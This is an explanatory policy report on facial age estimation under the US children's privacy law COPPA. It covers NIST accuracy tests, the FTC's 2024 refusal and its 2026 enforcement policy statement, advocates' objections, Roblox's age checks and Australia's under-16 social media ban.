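These figures are hard to compare with the applicants' figures for skin tone. Yoti sorts faces using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. NIST rejected that scale because a photograph does not reliably show skin colour, and because software can also respond to features such as cheekbones and eyebrows. Instead, it used country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity and left out countries such as the US, where people's ancestors came from several continents. The regional figures therefore do not cover people born in the US. In the arrest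 photographs, which do come from the US, yoti-001 again overestimated young women's ages much more often than young men's.

Nor do the results answer CDT's questions about transgender and disabled people, as NIST compared groups only by age, sex and birthplace.

If the software overestimates a girl's age, her younger brother or sister loses some of the protection COPPA is meant to provide. A mother whose age it underestimates has to find a card or an identity document. The applicants' own figures suggest that women aged 25 to 35 are more likely than men to be turned away. This is consistent with NIST's finding that girls pass more often, because software that is less precise for women can make both errors more often. In the office portraits of people aged 18 to 30, yoti-001's mean absolute error was 4.7 years for women and 3.2 for men.

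### Newer software and the choice of threshold

By the end of August 2025, NIST had tested 33 programs. Yoti's newest entry passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds, down from 11.0%, but twelve programs did better, including Idemia's at 1.9% and one from Regula Forensics at 2.4%. If nobody under 14 passed, even Idemia's program would average a pass rate of about 0.28% across ages 6 to 17, nine times the rate that the applicants had claimed for Yoti in 2023.

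The contrast is sharper on the border pictures, where yoti-003 passed 7.7% of boys and 19.7% of girls aged 14 to 17, while Idemia's program passed 0.5% of boys and 1.3% of girls. For girls, yoti-003 was no better than the 2023 version. The problem of poor photographs can evidently be overcome, and the large errors are not inherent in estimating age from a face.

A company with weaker software can compensate by raising the threshold. To pass no more than 1% of 17-year-olds in the office portraits, yoti-001 would need a threshold of 32, yoti-003 one of 30, and Idemia's program one of 26. But a higher threshold would also reject more parents. Giving every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated that yoti-001 would reject 8.2% of adults at a threshold of 25 and 19.9% at 31.

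Yoti-001's rejection rate of 8.2% is lower than an error-free program's would be. At a threshold of 25, an error-free program would reject everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13%. Yoti-001 rejected fewer people mainly because it overestimated many young adults' ages. Idemia's program rejected 14%. A program can therefore seem more convenient for parents because it is worse at recognising young people.

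The weakest program in the test, from the Chinese developer Hangzhuo AIlu, passed 52% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. Any company may use a consent method once the FTC has approved it, so approving the method with that threshold but no accuracy requirement would have let a company use software this weak.

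## What has happened to face-based age checks in US policy since?

As of December 2026, no new application from anyone to use facial age estimation for parental consent can be found, nor can any FTC approval of the method. In December 2025, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Parental consent mechanisms under COPPA* still ended with the refusal of 29 March 2024. The COPPA Rule's list of consent methods did not include age estimation in August 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the FTC can approve a method years before adding it to the list.

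However, the FTC has changed its position on a related use of the same software. In February 2026 it promised not to bring COPPA cases against many websites that estimate a visitor's age from a face, even if the visitor turns out to be a child and no parent has agreed. The policy helps sites find out whether a user is a child, but it does not approve face scans as a way for parents to give consent.

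### The 2025 amendments

The FTC was already rewriting the COPPA Rule when it refused the application. It had published its proposals in January 2024, and the commissioners approved the final text in January 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which sets out and explains the amendments, appeared in the Federal Register that April.

Several of the changes made consent easier to obtain. A parent who uses a payment card no longer has to pay a charge. One safe harbor program objected that children under 13 increasingly have debit cards, but the FTC replied that the program had cited no data. The agency also allowed consent by text message, but restricted it like consent by email, because a child could answer a message meant for a parent.

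The FTC also added Riyo's method of matching a face to an ID to the list, ten years after approving it. Some commenters objected to the privacy risks and to the cost or accuracy of human review. The FTC then specified that operators must delete the ID and the selfie "promptly" after the match. It kept the requirement that trained staff confirm the match, reasoning that they make a correct decision more likely. It declined another commenter's request for mandatory bias assessments because human review could reduce the risk of bias.

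Human review would be much less useful for age estimation. A reviewer can compare a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence, but with only a selfie, they would have no date of birth to check the software's estimate against and could only guess the person's age themselves.

The FTC turned down requests to allow for age estimation elsewhere in the Rule, on "mixed audience" sites. These sites are directed to children, but children are not their main audience. They may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA's protections only to those under 13. An industry commenter wanted them to be able to estimate age from photographs without triggering COPPA. The FTC answered that it had not intended any such exception and that the Rule applies to personal information collected online from children. The sites therefore needed a parent's permission to photograph a child, even though they wanted the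 photograph to find out whether the visitor was a child.

Some commenters suggested prompt deletion as the solution, and one safe harbor program proposed an exception for facial images that a company uses briefly to check age or obtain parental consent. The FTC declined because biometric technologies "still vary in terms of efficacy across use cases and across providers" and because even brief storage puts the data at risk of a breach. It did create an exception for recordings of a child's voice, which an operator may use to answer the child's request if it deletes them immediately. The agency had followed that policy on voice recordings since 2017.

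Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the COPPA amendments but called the lack of an exception for age checks a missed opportunity. He wanted operators to be able to collect children's data solely to verify age, provided they deleted it promptly afterwards. Ferguson later became chairman, and the FTC adopted much the same position 13 months after his statement.

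### The workshop and the policy statement

State laws had made the conflict with COPPA harder to ignore. By October 2025, eight states had enacted some form of social media restriction for minors, according to *FTC Throws Its Weight Behind Age-Verification at Public Workshop* (Larkin, 2026). The Supreme Court had also upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where at least a third of the content is "adult". Checking ages to comply with a state law could mean collecting children's data without the consent COPPA requires.

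The FTC held its online *Age Verification Workshop* on 28 January 2026. Ferguson told participants that the agency should "push COPPA as far as we legally can to protect kids". Two of the three applicants from 2023 took part. The agenda lists Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, and SuperAwesome's chief privacy officer, Amy Lawrence, on a panel about deploying age checks at scale. PRIVO's chief executive spoke on another panel. Larkin reported that SuperAwesome's representative said accurate age checks could improve compliance with COPPA and allow more precise ad targeting.

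In *Closing Remarks for Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Age Verification Technologies*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argued that COPPA should not hinder technology that protects children. He also acknowledged that panelists had raised concerns about accuracy, privacy and how easily users can bypass the checks, and he asked researchers for evidence on which methods work best in which settings. The FTC announced its new policy four weeks later, too soon for much of that research to have been done.

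The commissioners voted 2-0 for the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, which the agency issued on 25 February 2026. It applies to mixed-audience sites and to general-audience sites, which are not directed to children. The FTC uses "age verification" broadly, to include estimating age from a face and inferring it from other signals as well as confirming it. Under the policy, the agency will not bring a COPPA Rule case over data that an operator collects without parental consent to determine a user's age, if the operator:

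- uses or discloses the data for no other purpose;
- keeps the data no longer than it needs to determine the user's age, then deletes it promptly;
- shares the data only with companies that it has taken reasonable steps to vet, and that promise in writing to protect and delete it;
- tells parents and children in its privacy policy what it collects for the check;
- employs reasonable security safeguards;
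- takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

The operator must also comply with the rest of the COPPA Rule. Sites directed primarily to children are excluded and must still treat every user as a child. A cartoon site for six-year-olds therefore cannot skip parental consent for visitors who look 14 in a photo.

These conditions leave much to the operator's judgment. The FTC set no maximum error rate and did not require independent testing or similar accuracy for girls and boys. It accepts written promises from the companies that handle the data, whereas EPIC, CDD and Fairplay had asked in 2023 for an independent audit of Yoti. The agency also did not make clear whether an operator may use the resulting age, as opposed to the photograph, for other purposes, such as the ad targeting discussed at the workshop.

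The policy does not change the law. The FTC can withdraw it and can still pursue individual cases. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA, and the policy does not bind them.

### Checking a child and checking a parent

The 2023 application concerned checking that a parent is an adult, while the 2026 policy concerns checking the user's age. Suppose a ten-year-old opens a mixed-audience game. The operator can now ask for a selfie to estimate the user's age, and if it meets the policy's conditions, the FTC will not object to the lack of a parent's permission for the picture. Once the software estimates that the user is ten, the operator must obtain parental consent before collecting the child's data for other purposes. If the child's mother then offers a selfie to show that she is an adult, the policy does not cover that check, and the operator still has no FTC approval to rely on.

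Checking a parent's face and checking a child's raised different legal problems. With the parent, the doubt was whether a face was good enough evidence that the adult was the child's parent. COPPA protects children's data, so it never prevented companies from photographing a consenting adult. With the child, taking the selfie was itself the problem, and the FTC could deal with that by promising not to enforce the COPPA Rule. A similar promise would not make an adult's face better evidence of parenthood.

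The software also has to be more precise to tell a child under 13 from a teenager than to tell a child from a parent. It would have to overestimate a ten-year-old's age by 15 years to pass them as a parent, but by only three to pass them as 13. For a 12-year-old, an error of one year is enough. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that NIST found a mean error of 3.08 years. Errors tend to be smaller for children than for adults, but a 12-year-old could still easily pass as 13.

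A site could allow for this by treating anyone who appears to be under 16 as a possible child. That would include a 12-year-old whom the software estimated to be 15, but also a 14-year-old whose age it estimated correctly. The 14-year-old would then have to prove their age in another way or be treated as a child. The threshold of 25 had created a similar problem for young parents. The FTC left each site to decide how to balance these errors.

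If the policy works, sites will identify more children, so they will also have to ask more parents for consent.

### The dispute over the policy

The FTC's main argument is that the usual alternative, asking users how old they are, works badly because a child can type in an earlier birth year. More reliable checks would let sites apply their protections to children who now pass as older. The FTC's announcement of the policy quoted Mufarrige calling these tools "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades".

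Yoti, which sells such checks, welcomed the change. Yoti's policy chief, Julie Dawson, wrote that the FTC "does not want COPPA to stand in the way of responsible deployment", in a LinkedIn post quoted in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. She also hoped that new rules would begin to resolve what she called the "actual knowledge" paradox. The paradox is that a general-audience site that never checks ages can avoid learning that a user is under 13, and so avoid COPPA's duties.

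The policy removes only part of that incentive. A site no longer risks an FTC case for taking the selfie, but if the software identifies an 11-year-old, the FTC will treat the site as knowing that the user is a child. A company can still avoid that knowledge by choosing not to check ages.

Privacy advocates object that the policy encourages the data collection COPPA was meant to limit. David Greene, senior counsel at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that collecting data for age checks "poses the very threats that COPPA is designed to address". His statement appears in EPIC's *FTC declines to enforce a kids privacy law for data collected* (2026), an excerpt from a report by The Verge. According to the report, the messaging service Discord disclosed a breach in 2025 that might have exposed about 70,000 users' government IDs, which an outside vendor had collected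 to review appeals about age.

The Discord breach involved identity documents, so it does not show that a promptly deleted selfie is equally dangerous. But face-based systems make mistakes, and people whose ages are estimated wrongly need a way to appeal. If the appeal requires an ID, a company may end up holding the documents that age estimation was supposed to make unnecessary.

The three advocacy groups that opposed the 2023 application wrote to the FTC on 18 March 2026 about its age verification enforcement policy. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for the FTC to Revise Its COPPA Age Verification Enforcement Policy* (2026), they argued that the policy inverts COPPA's core protection because it lets a company collect some of a child's data before asking the parent. According to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026), the groups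 welcomed the FTC's effort but thought its policy "sets a weak federal floor for age verification data practices". They wanted the agency to revise the policy and write stronger standards into the COPPA Rule.

The objection about the order of events is right, but requiring consent first would bring back the circular problem, since a site would have to contact a parent before it knew whether the visitor was a child. The groups' case for stricter standards is stronger. Requiring independent testing or audited deletion would still let sites check ages, and parents would not have to rely only on a company's word that the check was accurate and the picture was deleted.

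Both sides therefore have reasons to want the Rule itself changed. In February 2026 the FTC said it intended to begin a review of the Rule's treatment of age checks "in the coming months". It is unclear whether that review has formally begun. The policy will remain in force until the FTC withdraws it or publishes final amendments on the subject. That could take years, since the agency first asked for comments on the previous amendments in July 2019 and approved them in January 2025. The new review might not cover parental consent methods, because the FTC has described its subject only as age-verification mechanisms.

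### Roblox

Meanwhile, companies are using age checks more. Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox were stepping up efforts to identify children's accounts, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, shows why the checks may not be enough.

In June 2026 Roblox introduced account tiers with different restrictions by age (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). The company was also rolling out facial age checks for young users while facing lawsuits and investigations over allegations that children had been exposed to predators on the platform (Abrahamson, 2026, *Roblox Rolls Out Facial Age Verification for Young Users*).

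Evidence of errors in Roblox's face-based age checks is limited. CaraComp's *Roblox Age Verification Face* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells facial recognition software, relayed reports that the checks had put adults and minors in the wrong age groups and that verified logins had sold for about $4. It also said the FTC and state authorities were reviewing the checks. This second-hand account cannot establish how often the errors and sales occurred or confirm an FTC inquiry.

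Account resale is still a plausible weakness, because even a perfectly accurate scan shows only who was in front of the camera at the time. An adult who buys an account that a child has verified could appear to other users as a child. Parental consent could have a similar problem, since anyone with access to a verified parent's email account might have been able to reuse the record that SuperAwesome planned to keep.

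Australia's online safety regulator provided firmer evidence of a problem in August 2026, when it found that Roblox still allowed adults to contact children after years of promising to stop it, according to *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child* (Moon, 2026). Roblox pledged changes. The finding shows that introducing age checks had not been enough to separate adults from children. It does not prove that the face checks were inaccurate, since adults could also reach children through borrowed accounts or features that the age limits did not restrict.

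### Australia's ban and a consent standard

Australia has gone further than the US, where the FTC's policy allows age checks but doesn't require them. Since December 2025, Australian law has barred children under 16 from social media and required platforms to check users' ages. Larkin reported that Meta removed more than half a million accounts in about the first month. The ban depends on the user's age, so it doesn't raise the question the FTC faced in 2024 of whether a consenting adult is the child's parent.

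A working group at the standards body of the engineering association IEEE is developing a framework for verifying parental consent, according to McConvey (2026), in *IEEE developing parental consent standard for online age assurance*. A standard could give companies a common way to test consent methods, including how often a method accepts someone who is not the parent. Future applicants could use the test results as evidence, though the standard would not replace FTC approval.
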